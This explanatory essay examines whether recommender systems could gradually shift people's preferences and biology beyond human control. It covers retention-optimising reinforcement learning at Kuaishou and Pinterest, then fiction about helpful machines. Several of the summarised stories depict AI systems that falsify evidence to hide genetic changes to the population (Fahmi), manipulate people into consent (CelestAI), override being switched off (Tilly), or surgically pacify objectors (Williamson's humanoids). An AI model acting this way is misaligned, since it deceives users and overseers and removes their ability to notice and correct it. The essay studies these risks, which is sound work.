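# Gradual loss of human control to recommender systems that shape preferences and biology

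## What are recommender systems, and what would losing control to them mean?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, using data on past behaviour. The items may be videos, posts, products, songs or possible partners. In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon count the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix as central examples, and search engines and shopping sites as less central ones because their users state what they are looking for. These systems reach a large part of humanity. Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp together averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), though that count includes people who only send messages.

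Recommender systems learn from the people who use them. The fear of gradually losing control is that, as these systems learn to increase some measured behaviour, they might change what people want, and perhaps their bodies, until people no longer control the outcome. This fear applies to ordinary commercial software, even if it has no plans of its own.

### How a recommendation reaches the screen

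Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has to answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each within half a second, according to its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). No detailed model can examine billions of videos in that time, so most large recommenders work in stages. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages used at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. A fast first stage cuts billions of items to thousands, slower models score what remains, and a last pass adjusts the order for business reasons such as variety.

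Suppose that Ana opens a video app at half past ten in the evening. All the numbers in her case are invented.

Candidate selection, which engineers call retrieval, comes first. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) explains a common design, in which one neural network turns a user's history into a list of numbers and a second network does the same for each item. Ana's list is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), and the list for a three-minute video about restoring a rusty knife is (0.8, 0.0, 0.5). The system multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results: 0.72 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.92. Of 500 million videos, the thousand with the highest totals move on to the next stage. The knife video and a Spanish lesson are among them.

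Scoring comes next. A larger model predicts what Ana would do with each candidate. For the knife video it gives a probability of 0.40 that she watches to the end, 0.05 that she likes it, 0.01 that she shares it and 0.20 that she swipes it away within a second. Engineers have set weights of 1, 4, 10 and −0.5 for these four events, so the score is 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.60. The Spanish lesson, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.06, 0.005 and 0.30, gets 0.39. Pinterest's published formula has the same shape,

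s(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x),

where each p is a predicted response to item x and each w is a weight. One of Pinterest's weights is negative: it lowers the score of images that people tend to open and abandon almost at once.

The system then ranks the thousand candidates by score and applies its final rules. The knife video ends up second and the Spanish lesson thirty-first, and Ana never scrolls far enough to see the lesson.

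She watches the knife video to the end and does not press "like". The log records her identifier, the video, its position, the time and the seconds watched. It does not show what she would have done with the Spanish lesson if that had come second. Matveev and colleagues treat it as a central difficulty of the field that the data contain responses only to what an earlier version of the system showed.

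Ana's history now ends with the knife video, so her list of numbers moves towards similar videos. The scoring model had given a probability of 0.40 to an event that happened, so the next round of training raises its forecast for similar people and videos slightly, to perhaps 0.41. Tomorrow more restoration videos pass the first stage, and Ana's responses to them become data for the day after. This cycle, in which recommendations change behaviour and the behaviour becomes data for later recommendations, is called a feedback loop. Kuaishou's feedback loop uses about 18 billion training examples a day.

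### The next click and the next visit

The system in Ana's case is myopic. It counts only her response to the item in front of her. Engineers can lengthen its optimisation horizon, meaning how far into the future it counts rewards during training, and the usual method is reinforcement learning. This kind of training adjusts a policy (the rule by which a system chooses what to show next, given what it has observed) so as to raise the total reward over a sequence of actions. The total usually takes the form

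R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that the knife video brings 0.60 now but leaves Ana sated, so that her next two responses bring 0.20 each. The total is 0.60 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.94. The Spanish lesson brings only 0.39 now, but suppose it leaves her curious, and her next two responses bring 0.50 each. That total is 0.39 + 0.45 + 0.41 = 1.25. A myopic system would show the knife video, and a far-sighted one would show the lesson. With other numbers, the far-sighted system would choose something that Ana regrets, so a longer horizon is not in itself good or bad for her. Matveev and colleagues explain that one-step methods assume the user's situation at each moment does not depend on what the system did before. Multi-step methods drop that assumption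 and treat the user's later state as something that the system's choices affect and that the total reward depends on. A training objective has what theorists call an influence incentive if it makes changing the user a way to score higher.

Kuaishou has used a system of this type for years. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning to shorten the time between the end of one visit and the start of the next. In the paper's formal model, the recommender is the agent and the users are its environment. At each request, the policy sets the weights on eight predictions, including watch time, likes, follows and comments, and the user receives the six videos with the highest weighted scores. In a live test, people in the reinforcement-learning group opened the app more often than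 people in a group whose weights were tuned by an older method. The difference settled at 0.45% after about a hundred days, and the company then launched the system in full.

Return visits are hard to optimise for directly, because they come late and have many causes besides the last video. Pinterest's engineers instead looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts later visits. Saving an image and exploring related ones in depth predicted more return visits, and shallow browsing across many topics predicted fewer, once they adjusted the browsing measure for how much each person had seen. They then added predictions of the promising behaviour to the scoring formula, which makes an otherwise ordinary predictive system give more weight to the longer term without reinforcement learning. In one such test, weekly active users rose by about 0.1%. Another of their rewards doubles the training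 weight of an example when someone engages with an image unlike any of their established interests. The stated purpose is to help people build connections to new uses of the site. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a further Pinterest experiment, which ran for two months with around 12 million people in each group and raised by roughly 1% the rate at which people came back to click on images they had saved.

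### What large platforms use in 2025 and 2026

In places, a single generative model is replacing the staged design. Kuaishou's OneRec assigns each video a code of three symbols, much as a language model breaks text into tokens, and then generates the codes of videos to show a user. It produces 512 candidates, and a second model, trained on clicks, likes, watch time and other responses, picks among them. In a one-week test on Kuaishou's two main apps, with 400 million daily users, OneRec increased time spent by 0.54% in one app and 1.24% in the other compared with the staged system. By June 2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests.

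OneRec's training includes reinforcement learning, but Matveev and colleagues point out that it learns to agree with the model that scores its output and does not optimise long-term reward. Its successor, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), learns from users' real responses, but still one video at a time. It compares how long a person watched a video with how long the same person watched others of similar length. A video in the top quarter counts as +1, one that the person marked "dislike" counts as −1, and training ignores the rest. Time spent in the two apps rose by another 0.467% and 0.741%. The engineers describe the deployment as a chance for self-improvement "within a continuous feedback loop".

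Recommender systems have also begun to use language models. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a small version of the Gemini language model reads the titles of videos a person has watched, then writes short descriptions of that person's interests and suggests some new topics the person might like. Another model finds matching videos, which are ranked alongside the other candidates. In a live test of more than thirty days on a video platform with billions of users, watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. These effects are small for any one person, but the engineers argue that they are large in total.

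The social network X published the code of its main feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reported. According to X's accompanying description, the feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and from other accounts. A model based on Grok, the language model of X's parent company, predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted combination of these predictions. The company wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", as quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

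Meta has published less detail. It told investors that better recommendations had led people to spend 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads in the third quarter of 2025 (Meta, 2025). On the fourth-quarter earnings call, executives said the company was working on merging language models with its recommendation systems (StatementDog, transcript of Meta's 2025 Q4 earnings call).

### Preference, engagement and control

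All of these results measure engagement, meaning behaviour such as clicks, watch time or return visits that a company records and optimises for. A preference is what a person wants or values. Engagement is often good evidence of preferences, but what people engage with can differ from what they want or value.

Ana meant to practise Spanish and be asleep by eleven. By 11:40 she has watched fourteen restoration videos, and every entry in the log counts as a success. On Sunday morning, looking at a list of the week's viewing, she says she would have liked two of those videos, then the lesson, then sleep. She did enjoy all fourteen, and the log correctly records what she chose from moment to moment. But she is now judging by a different standard, close to the one Vendrov and Nixon propose, which is what users would want "if they had more information and more time to deliberate".

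Platforms sometimes ask people directly about their interests. In a survey at Google, Wang and colleagues showed people a few videos they had recently watched and a label for the topic. Of those who answered, 71% said they were strongly interested in seeing more. Poor labels may explain some of the other answers, but people don't always want more of what they watch.

A recommendation can also change what people choose without changing their preferences. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the viewing of two million Netflix users that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it. It also estimates that replacing Netflix's current system with a list of popular titles would cut engagement by 12%. The paper declines to translate these figures into value for users. The figures also don't show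 that anyone's tastes changed, since a person may not have known that the film was there. A preference shift is a change over time in what a person wants or values, whatever its cause. If Ana no longer cares about Spanish in six months, even on a Sunday morning, her preferences have shifted, but the app may or may not have contributed.

Human control here means people's ability to notice where a system is taking them, judge that direction by standards the system did not produce, and change it. Kuaishou's engineers did all three with OneRec. They found that, without intervention, it showed many more clips from "viral content farms", accounts that mass-produce recycled videos. They judged this bad for the platform, although the clips held attention, and lowered the reward for them. Exposure to such clips fell by 9.59% while watch time held steady.

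That was a company's control over its own product. Users have much less control. Vendrov and Nixon observe that feeds often have customisation settings, but almost nobody uses them because it takes effort. Outsiders may find it hard even to notice a problem. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged X's new code less transparent than it might first appear. Earlier versions contained measurements that singled out Elon Musk's posts and compared Republican posts with Democratic ones. A trained model now controls the selection, so someone reading the code can no longer expect to find a preference for one person or party written as a rule.

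### The fear as five claims

Vendrov and Nixon mention the possibility of "a slow but unstoppable trend towards the elimination of human agency" as a danger of recommenders that serve people well. People might come to trust such systems with more and more decisions. In a note added in 2021, they said the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was weak. The worry has several versions, and the one about systems that shape preferences rests on five separate claims.

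1. The system can change people. What Ana sees this year affects what she wants next year, beyond affecting what she picks tonight.
2. The system's objective rewards doing so. Some changes in Ana would make her easier to predict or more likely to return, and training favours whatever brings those changes about, whether or not any engineer intended it.
3. The changes last and accumulate. They do not fade when Ana puts the phone away for a month, and each one becomes the starting point for the next.
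4. People lose the ability to correct the changes. Ana stops noticing them, or judges them by tastes that the system helped to form, or notices and objects but has no means of altering the system.
5. The effect reaches whole societies. It touches enough people, or enough of the institutions they run, that no outside group remains to put things right. This would be one route to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over economy, culture and state step by step, without a sudden takeover by AI.

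What the first and third claims describe could also happen through biology. A system that affects sleep would act on the body as well as on tastes, and one that ranks possible partners might affect who has children with whom. These changes could be harder to reverse than changes in taste.

The first claim could be true without the second, because a system might change people by accident and in no particular direction. If the third were false, a person or a country could recover by switching the system off. The fourth distinguishes loss of control from the ordinary influence that advertisers, teachers and friends have always had. A large number of users is not enough to establish the fifth, because a system that pushed a billion people in a billion different directions might leave a society much as it was.

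## How has fiction shown people handing their choices to machines?

Fiction about losing control to helpful machines is much older than recommender systems. In some stories, the machine alters people to meet its target. In others, people accept its comfort or good advice and eventually no longer decide much for themselves. Four stories about such help, published between 1909 and 2023, are relevant to the fourth claim behind the fear, that people lose the ability to correct what a system is doing to them.

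### When nobody understands the machine

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined humanity living underground, each person alone in a six-sided room. People press buttons for food, music, baths and conversation, and the Book of the Machine lists which button to press for any need. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music through a screen, is content. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, wants to see the stars from the surface.

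The Machine has no stated target. Its builders meant it to carry out people's wishes, and for most of the story it does, to a standard its users have learnt to accept. For instance, its images of faces lose subtle expressions, but Vashti thinks they are good enough for practical purposes.

Leaving gets harder by stages. At first anyone may request a breathing mask and get a permit to visit the surface, though respectable people don't bother. Kuno climbs out without a permit through an old ventilation shaft, and the Mending Apparatus, which does the Machine's repairs, drags him back. Over the following years, the Central Committee abolishes breathing masks. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer reach their subject matter, then find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when compiled from earlier lectures. Everyone believes people cannot live on the surface. Kuno has seen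 a woman who came from there, but his mother decides he is mad, and without masks nobody can go and check.

The law professor Daniel Solove, writing for TeachPrivacy, likens this taste for second-hand knowledge to the AI summaries of web searches that readers now get instead of the original pages. In *When the Machine Stops*, March-Russel interprets the story as being about people becoming less able to imagine another way of living and share it with others.

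In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the first faults that people fail to get corrected are small. Vashti hears gasping sighs in the symphonies she calls up and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it takes complaints only through the committee she is complaining about. Nothing improves, and in time she hears the sighs as part of the melody. Other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater in the same way. At first Vashti recognises the fault but can't get it fixed. Later she no longer considers it a fault, because her standard for good music has become whatever the Machine plays.

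Nobody plans any of this. Each engineer masters a portion of the original directions and understands less and less of his neighbours' work, until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". The Central Committee announces the great changes, but it is only giving way to pressures whose source no one knows.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the beds eventually stop arriving, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and the Machine fails for good, killing the people who depend on it. Kuno objects to the Machine earlier, while everything still works. He tells his mother that it has taken away their sense of space and of touch, and that it "develops — but not on our lines". His complaint would still apply if the Machine were maintained well enough never to break down.

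### Whom the advice serves

In Ken Liu's *The Perfect Match* (2012), the machine's owner has something to sell. Sai, a paralegal, follows the suggestions of Tilly, an assistant that speaks through his phone and the cameras in his flat. Tilly wakes him at the best point in his sleep cycle with music to suit his mood. When he wants to make coffee, it gives him a coupon and sends him to a new smoothie shop instead. It also chooses the women he dates, and predicts that he will be in love with the next one for at least six months.

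Tilly's suggestions fit Sai's tastes. They also earn advertising money for Centillion, the company that runs Tilly, and steer Sai towards a daily spending level that Tilly has calculated for him. Sai sees no conflict, since he thinks advertising matches people with things they would like anyway.

His doubts begin on the date. During a lull in the conversation, Tilly suggests a Japanese dessert, and he finds he is craving something sweet. He cannot tell whether Tilly detected the craving or created it. Similarly, the Netflix estimates measure how much recommendations raise viewing, but not whether they serve existing wishes or create new ones.

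Sai finds it harder than he expected to stop using Tilly. He switches Tilly off at the table, and his date is shocked and goes home early. That night he turns off his phone too. Tilly still wakes him the next morning as usual, because Centillion built in an override, reasoning that most users would want one.

On the night of the date, Sai's neighbour Jenny, who was plotting against Centillion, had driven him to a run-down part of the city. Some people looking for homes had preferred to live among their own race, so Centillion ranked property listings to suit them. It hid no listings but moved some far down the page. Segregation increased and reinforced itself, and poorer districts decayed. Each of those searchers got results that matched a preference, though few of them may have wanted the city that resulted. This is the closest any of the four stories comes to the feedback loop of a real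 recommender.

Jenny's plot fails, and Centillion's founder, Christian Rinn, offers her and Sai jobs instead of punishing them. First, though, he asks Sai to recall his own mother's phone number, and Sai relies on Tilly so heavily that he cannot do it without help. Rinn argues that people have moved so much of their memory into such systems that destroying Centillion would only make room for a replacement, probably a worse one. He wants to hire Sai and Jenny because people who can see through and resist Tilly's suggestions are the best people to improve them.

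Liu's rebels are not innocent either, since Jenny had moved in next door to recruit Sai. Asked in Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight* whether people should embrace or worry about algorithms that decide for them, Liu began by saying that it depends on one's perspective.

In Kritzer's *Better Living Through Algorithms* (2023), a university laboratory, rather than advertisers, gives an AI the goal of making people happier. The AI starts from published research and measures which suggestions work. The result is an app called Abelique. Linnea, an office worker, installs it because her boss insists. It tells her what to wear and cook, when to go home and when to sleep. It steers her away from Twitter and has her draw every day, which she gave up at about age ten. Because people ignore automatic reminders, the app has its users phone one another, and later sends them to meet in parks and coffee shops.

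Linnea can leave Abelique whenever she likes, and the less she uses the app, the less it requires of her. She gradually stops using it after people selling diet shakes and pyramid schemes overrun the community and a recorded advertisement replaces her wake-up call. Without the routine, she stops drawing and watches reality television. Then a woman she met through Abelique writes, without any prompting from the app, to ask whether she misses painting. She does, and the two go to a park to paint.

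The app had twice tried to get Linnea to buy watercolours, but both times she bought coloured pencils. Then another user, on the app's instructions, gave her a set of watercolours. Months later, no longer using the app, she chooses to take them to the park. Abelique helped cause this preference shift, and she is glad of it. But she had less control over the app than she felt she had. She let it see her wardrobe and plan her groceries without knowing who ran it or that she was part of an experiment. She could judge it only by its results, which were good because the laboratory running it meant well.

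### Advice that is always right

Scott Alexander's *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), a very short parable known to readers as "The Whispering Earring", describes a magical earring whose advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone. A critic of the earring can't blame advertisers, as a critic of Tilly can, or repairs, as a critic of Forster's Machine can.

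The earring's first advice is to take it off. If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it. From then on it recommends whatever will make the wearer happiest, even if that is poor work followed by a day in bed. It begins with major decisions and moves on to bedtimes and breakfasts. In the last stage it speaks a language of hisses and clicks, each corresponding to a muscle movement, and the wearer comes to obey as automatically as people flinch at a loud noise.

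A book records the lives of 274 people who wore the earring. They usually end up rich and well loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that human reasoning and planning largely depend on, has wasted away. A visiting sage puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, then takes it off and has it locked in the treasure vaults. His visit shows that a wearer can remove the earring early on. Nothing fastens it in place later either, but by then the earring is choosing the wearer's hand movements, including the one needed to take it off.

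### Would the wearer's agreement be enough?

On the day of publication, one reader asked why it should matter who is living such a good life, so long as someone is. Scott Alexander asked in reply whether the reader would swallow a worm that eats their brain, takes over their goals, and then lives much the same life, only better.

The pseudonymous essay *Contra the Usual Interpretation of the Whispering Earring* (2026) gives the fullest defence of the wearer. It points out that the earring pursues no goal of its own and that the story contains no sign of anyone's values changing. It argues that if the wearer's neocortex has withered but the wearer still loves the same family and enjoys the same breakfast, only the earring could hold the wearer's memories and character. On this reading, the wearer has moved from the brain to the earring. The essay draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who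 argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and on Greg Egan's stories, in which an implanted "jewel" learns to copy a brain and then replaces it.

The essay also argues against the idea that effort and uncertainty are good in themselves, which it calls a "moralization of friction". Its author takes stimulants for attention deficit disorder and regards the medicated self as better able to do what both the medicated and unmedicated selves want. The essay counts the earring's first advice, a warning, in its favour and treats it as a rough form of informed consent, because a device meant to trap people could have kept quiet.

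Commenters replied that Egan's jewel copies the decisions a person would have made, whereas the earring makes better ones, which are therefore not the person's own. One wrote that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a chess program's moves, he would win more games but would be playing less chess himself. The essay's author answered that a wheelchair may weaken a partly paralysed man's legs while letting him go where he wants, and that anyone who enjoys chess can keep playing it. A Substack reader of *Contra the Usual Interpretation* suggested that the wearer might just become less and less conscious, with nothing carrying on inside the earring.

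The defence is harder to make because, according to the parable's records, everyone who disobeyed the earring regretted it. Its first advice was to take it off, so everyone who kept it on had disobeyed. Taken literally, this means that all 274 regretted wearing it, however well they lived, although the book's compilers may not have counted the first warning.

Much of this argument concerns whether the wearer survives and does well. Control is a separate matter, because it requires someone who could notice that the advice had gone wrong and stop following it. A commenter on an earlier post worried that the earring will act in character for its wearer only as long as that maximises happiness, and that a wearer reduced to reflexes would not notice if it stopped. The defence makes this problem worse, because if the wearer's mind now runs inside the earring, the earring both gives the advice and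 judges it, and the wearer's approval no longer tests anything.

The wearer in the parable loses control even though they would endorse every recommendation. Whether that is bad depends on why control matters. Someone who values control for its own sake will refuse the earring, but someone who values it only as protection against bad advice can accept, because the story guarantees good advice. No real system comes with such a guarantee. The 2026 essay acknowledges this and says the parable may be a fair warning about today's chatbots, which are neither perfectly competent nor reliably honest.

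The earlier post, Dentosal's *Sadly the Whispering Earring* (2026), is about one of those chatbots. Dentosal had used Anthropic's Claude as a diary and planner for a couple of months. Long-postponed tasks were getting done, new habits were holding, and eight-hour days of video games had become less appealing, though Dentosal allowed that spring might explain part of it. Claude kept replying that the day had gone well enough. Dentosal predicted becoming less of a perfectionist as a result, and was sad about this change in preferences but expected to be happy about it afterwards. Dentosal wondered whether relying on Claude was like using training wheels or like leaving a muscle unused, and guessed it was a bit of both, but one person's experience is not enough to tell.

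Readers of the original parable had looked for ways to keep the earring's benefits. One proposed wearing it for a day or two a week and removing it for a month if it ever gave an order with no plausible reason behind it. Another said the decision to wear it depended entirely on whether the wearer learns faster with it or stops learning. These rules are meant to keep wearers able to judge for themselves, so wearers have to adopt them before their judgement weakens.

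In a follow-up post quoted in the online discussion *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)*, Alexander explained that the parable was about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself", not about technology foreign to its user. A reader replied that technology is what gives ordinary people such power.

### How little machine learning the stories contain

The device in this debate most like a feed may be the "Consequence Glasses", which a reader of the 2012 post invented because the withered brain seemed to make the earring too easy to refuse. Instead of whispering orders, the glasses change how the options look. Dishonest salesmen look dishonest, salad tastes wonderful, and bad career advice comes in an annoying voice. A dial runs from 0, which is normal perception, to 1. The wearer makes every choice and never feels that anyone else is in charge. A ranked list has a somewhat similar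 effect, since people choose freely from what it shows them.

Science fiction seldom depicts such systems, Jo Lindsay Walton argues in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, published in January 2024 in *SFRA Review*, the journal of the Science Fiction Research Association. Walton looked mainly at short stories from the preceding decade. Most AI in use during those years was machine learning, in which engineers choose data and a measure of success and a program adjusts itself to score well. Most of the fiction was still about whether machines can feel, love or rebel. Walton argues that stories about humanlike machines are a poor guide to the harms of real ones, such as automated decisions that deepen inequality, because these harms have no good equivalent in human behaviour.

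Stories that do feature machine learning often distort it. Walton's examples include Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, in which a scientist wants to open the "black box" of an artificial girl's mind. Real models are hard to interpret because their patterns do not translate into human reasons, but Klara narrates the novel and explains herself throughout. Walton compares the genre to a semi-retired expert who has not kept up and corrects the people who have.

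Walton makes an exception for "algorithmic governmentality" fiction, about people living under platforms, scores and rankings, and lists Kritzer's story among the few with a mixed verdict. Walton also acknowledges that many of the criticised stories use robots to write about racism or labour, and expected that the arrival of ChatGPT might quickly change the situation.

The criticism fits some of the four stories better than others. The earring is right by magic, and Forster's Machine does not learn at all. Abelique learns by tracking how much each intervention helps, but it still gives orders that Linnea can hear and refuse. Tilly learns from Sai's searches and late-night viewing, but it also talks, worries about him and takes offence over his social life. Liu's property listings are the closest to an actual recommender, because Centillion gives no advice there and only changes the order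 of a list.

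## How has fiction shown machines changing human wants and bodies?

Centillion's property rankings in Liu's story rearranged a city but didn't change the tastes of the people looking for homes. In other stories a machine, or a society organised like one, meets its target by altering people. Six of these stories, published between 1932 and 2023, differ in how deliberate the change is. In some, a mind plans the change and hides it, while in others nobody plans it, which is closer to what happens when a company trains a feed to raise watch time.

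### The colour the grandson cannot see

The technology publication Every ran Mina Fahmi's *To Whom No Explanation Is Possible* (2023) as its first piece of science fiction. In the story, humanity has handed government to an artificial intelligence called the system after a nuclear war. The system has cured every disease, ended scarcity and averted climate change, and the Sahara is now a prairie. The makers of earlier models had required results that people could interpret. The handover removed that requirement, and people now rely on the system for all advanced research.

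The narrator, a young man, visits his grandfather for breakfast in a pine grove. The old man admires the turquoise in a drop of sap, but the narrator can see only brown and yellow. When he asks the system about it, it attributes the difference to the conditions in which some older people grew up.

The narrator's grandfather was a synthetic biologist before the war and keeps an old gene-reading machine in a lead-lined basement. The narrator uses it to test a hair from each of them. It reports that a difference in one gene has reduced his ability to see turquoise by 2%, and by 98% at one exact wavelength. He takes two hairs to a modern laboratory to confirm this, and the system reports that the relevant genes are identical. He asks for the sequences and compares them with the old printout. They match until position 722, where the old machine read A for the grandfather and G for the narrator,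 but the system gives A for both.

A longer scan in the basement also shows that the narrator has 0.3% less capacity than his grandfather for both abstract reasoning and recognising faces, and is slightly better at recognising parallel lines. The system's humanoid aides arrive, carry off the machine and fly him to an empty building, where the system admits that it is changing the genes of the whole population with airborne molecules and electromagnetic frequencies. When he asks why, it replies that the answer is beyond human understanding and that he should have faith. He may go home if he tells nobody, and the system will build a satellite to watch him.

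The reader never learns what the system optimises. Scientists had promised that it would follow "both the collective goodwill and that of every individual", and it says that it is charting "an optimal path", but it never says by what measure. The loss of turquoise could be a goal, a side effect or a trade-off for something else. The changes also form no obvious pattern. Weaker reasoning might make people easier to govern, but the scan also finds a small gain in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking.

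The story is clearer about how the change stayed hidden. It happens slowly, and the system puts the risk that anyone will notice within the next 20,000 years at 0.001%. If the 0.3% loss in abstract reasoning recurred every fifty years, roughly the gap between grandfather and grandson, there would be 400 such steps in that time. People at the end would have about 30% of the original capacity (0.997⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30), but nobody would have lived through more than a step or two. The system presents this slowness as a kindness that spares each individual any disruption.

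People could still detect a slow change by comparing themselves with their ancestors, so the system also controls the comparison. It falsifies the readings and has had most of the pre-war machines recycled on the grounds that radiation damaged them. Forster's Central Committee had much the same effect when it abolished breathing masks, which left nobody able to go to the surface and check. The narrator finds out only because his grandfather had lined a basement with lead. He has regained one part of human control, the ability to notice the change, but he still cannot do anything about it.

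### Making people content

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), human rulers shape people's wants and bodies without thinking machines. Ten World Controllers govern most of the planet and aim for stability, which they think requires busy factories and workers who like their work. Technicians grow embryos in bottles and shape them for particular jobs. Those meant for the lowest caste get less oxygen, which stunts body and mind. Future workers in the tropics learn to dislike cold before they leave the bottle, and future rocket engineers spend time upside down so they will be comfortable that way.

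In Huxley's *Brave New World*, officials also shape tastes. When babies of a low caste crawl towards picture books and roses, nurses set off alarms and electric shocks until the babies shrink from both. The planners have a commercial reason for including the roses. Earlier planners had taught the lower castes to love the countryside so that they would pay for transport to reach it. But enjoying the landscape cost nothing beyond the journey, so the planners switched to teaching a hatred of nature and a love of country sports, which require both equipment and a train ticket. This closely matches the second claim behind the fear, that preferences are shifted because the shift raises a measured quantity, although Huxley's officials do it deliberately and can explain why.

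In *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond, one of the ten Controllers, defends growing and conditioning people for their jobs by citing an experiment. The Controllers once settled Cyprus with 22,000 people from the highest caste and left them to run it. Nobody wanted the dull jobs, civil war killed 19,000 of them, and the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond concludes that a society needs people made to fit its lower jobs. The experiment doesn't establish that, since the settlers had also been grown in bottles and raised to expect superior work. John, who grew up on a reservation outside this society and formed his standards from Shakespeare, rejects the bargain and claims the right to be unhappy. Control in the novel stays with the ten Controllers rather than passing to a process, and everyone else in their society has been made unable to want it.

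In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), machines have taken over the job of keeping people content. Underhill sells clumsy robots in a small town. Walking home, he finds a new showroom of sleek black "humanoids" whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One offers him a free home trial, citing their success in "eliminating human unhappiness" on many other planets, and says they should discuss winding up his business. Its brochure shows a woman bent over a stove, then lounging while a humanoid waits on her.

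The humanoids do what they advertise. They take over the police, the banks and the housework, and they forbid most activities because someone might get hurt. They perform brain surgery on people who resist, which leaves them cheerful. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the inventor. His earlier discovery had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he designed the humanoids so that people could not misuse them. As a result, nobody can correct them either, including Sledge. He tries to destroy the centre that controls them, fails, and wakes from an operation happy, with no memory of what he did.

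Underhill sees the result and, terrified, hastily assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy too and needs no operation. Once a machine acts against people who say they are unhappy, what they say is no longer good evidence of how they feel. A system that relied on satisfaction surveys and could penalise low scores would have a milder version of the same problem.

### A safeguard that works to the letter

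Unlike Williamson's humanoids, which operate on people who object, the AI in *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, needs people's consent. According to TV Tropes' fan-written guide to the story, a toy company commissions an online game set in the world of My Little Pony, and an AI researcher named Hanna builds an artificial ruler for it. CelestAI, as readers call her, is driven only to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. She learns to copy human minds into the game, which destroys the original body. Hanna's rules forbid CelestAI to coerce anyone into being uploaded, or to edit an uploaded mind without spoken or written permission.

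CelestAI follows both rules, but the permission does not have to be informed or sober. She persuades David, a lonely student, by dwelling on his failures in dating. Lars, who backed the uploading business for the money, gets drunk on a single virtual beer, possibly because she has put alcohol into his bloodstream. She tries to persuade him while he is drunk.

Lars spends a miserable first month as a pony. He then learns that she could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it, and that he would have refused if she had offered this at the start. He asks why she didn't arrange events so that he would come to want the alteration, and she stares at him until he realises that she had. By then he has asked for the change, and she makes it.

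Each of these steps is formally a choice. But unlike the whispering earring, which began with a warning, CelestAI arranges circumstances so that people will agree. As people in essential but unsatisfying jobs leave for the game, ordinary life gets worse, which puts pressure on those who hold out. The last man on Earth refuses her and dies. She then turns the planet into computing hardware. Later she does the same to other galaxies, along with any inhabitants who don't fit her programmed definition of a human, and Hanna had written no rule to prevent this.

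TV Tropes calls *Friendship Is Optimal* a cosmic horror story, but adds that readers sometimes miss the warning because the virtual world seems so pleasant. The uploaded people consistently say they are happy, but CelestAI, the AI that runs the world, has edited many of their minds.

### Changes that nobody plans

In M. T. Anderson's novel *Feed* (2002), most Americans have a brain implant, the feed, that delivers messages, entertainment and advertising, usually from infancy. When Titus, a teenager, feels low, his feed almost always suggests something to buy. His girlfriend Violet, who got her implant late, at seven, tells him that companies sort people into a few types and then push each person towards a type because types are easier to sell to. As products become more basic to suit the types, she says, people get used to them and become more basic too.

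Violet tries to spoil her own profile by showing interest in things at random. Later her feed malfunctions and her body starts to fail with it. She applies for help paying for the repairs, but the companies refuse because her purchases show no pattern that would make her a reliable investment. They don't intend the refusal as punishment for her resistance.

The bodily change in *Feed* has a different cause. People are developing skin sores called lesions, apparently from pollution, though the government denies it. Because the stars of a popular show have them, teenagers begin to find them attractive, and one of Titus's friends pays to have artificial ones cut into her skin. This can happen without any company wanting sick customers, because advertising sells whatever people are looking at, including lesions. As with the sighs that Vashti learns to hear as part of the melody, people come to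 treat a fault that might have alarmed them as a matter of taste.

Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) reduces the idea further, to a machine trained only to make accurate forecasts. Sempere's *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the story's central problem: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." A forecaster that people listen to can become accurate by learning how the world works or by changing the world to match its forecasts.

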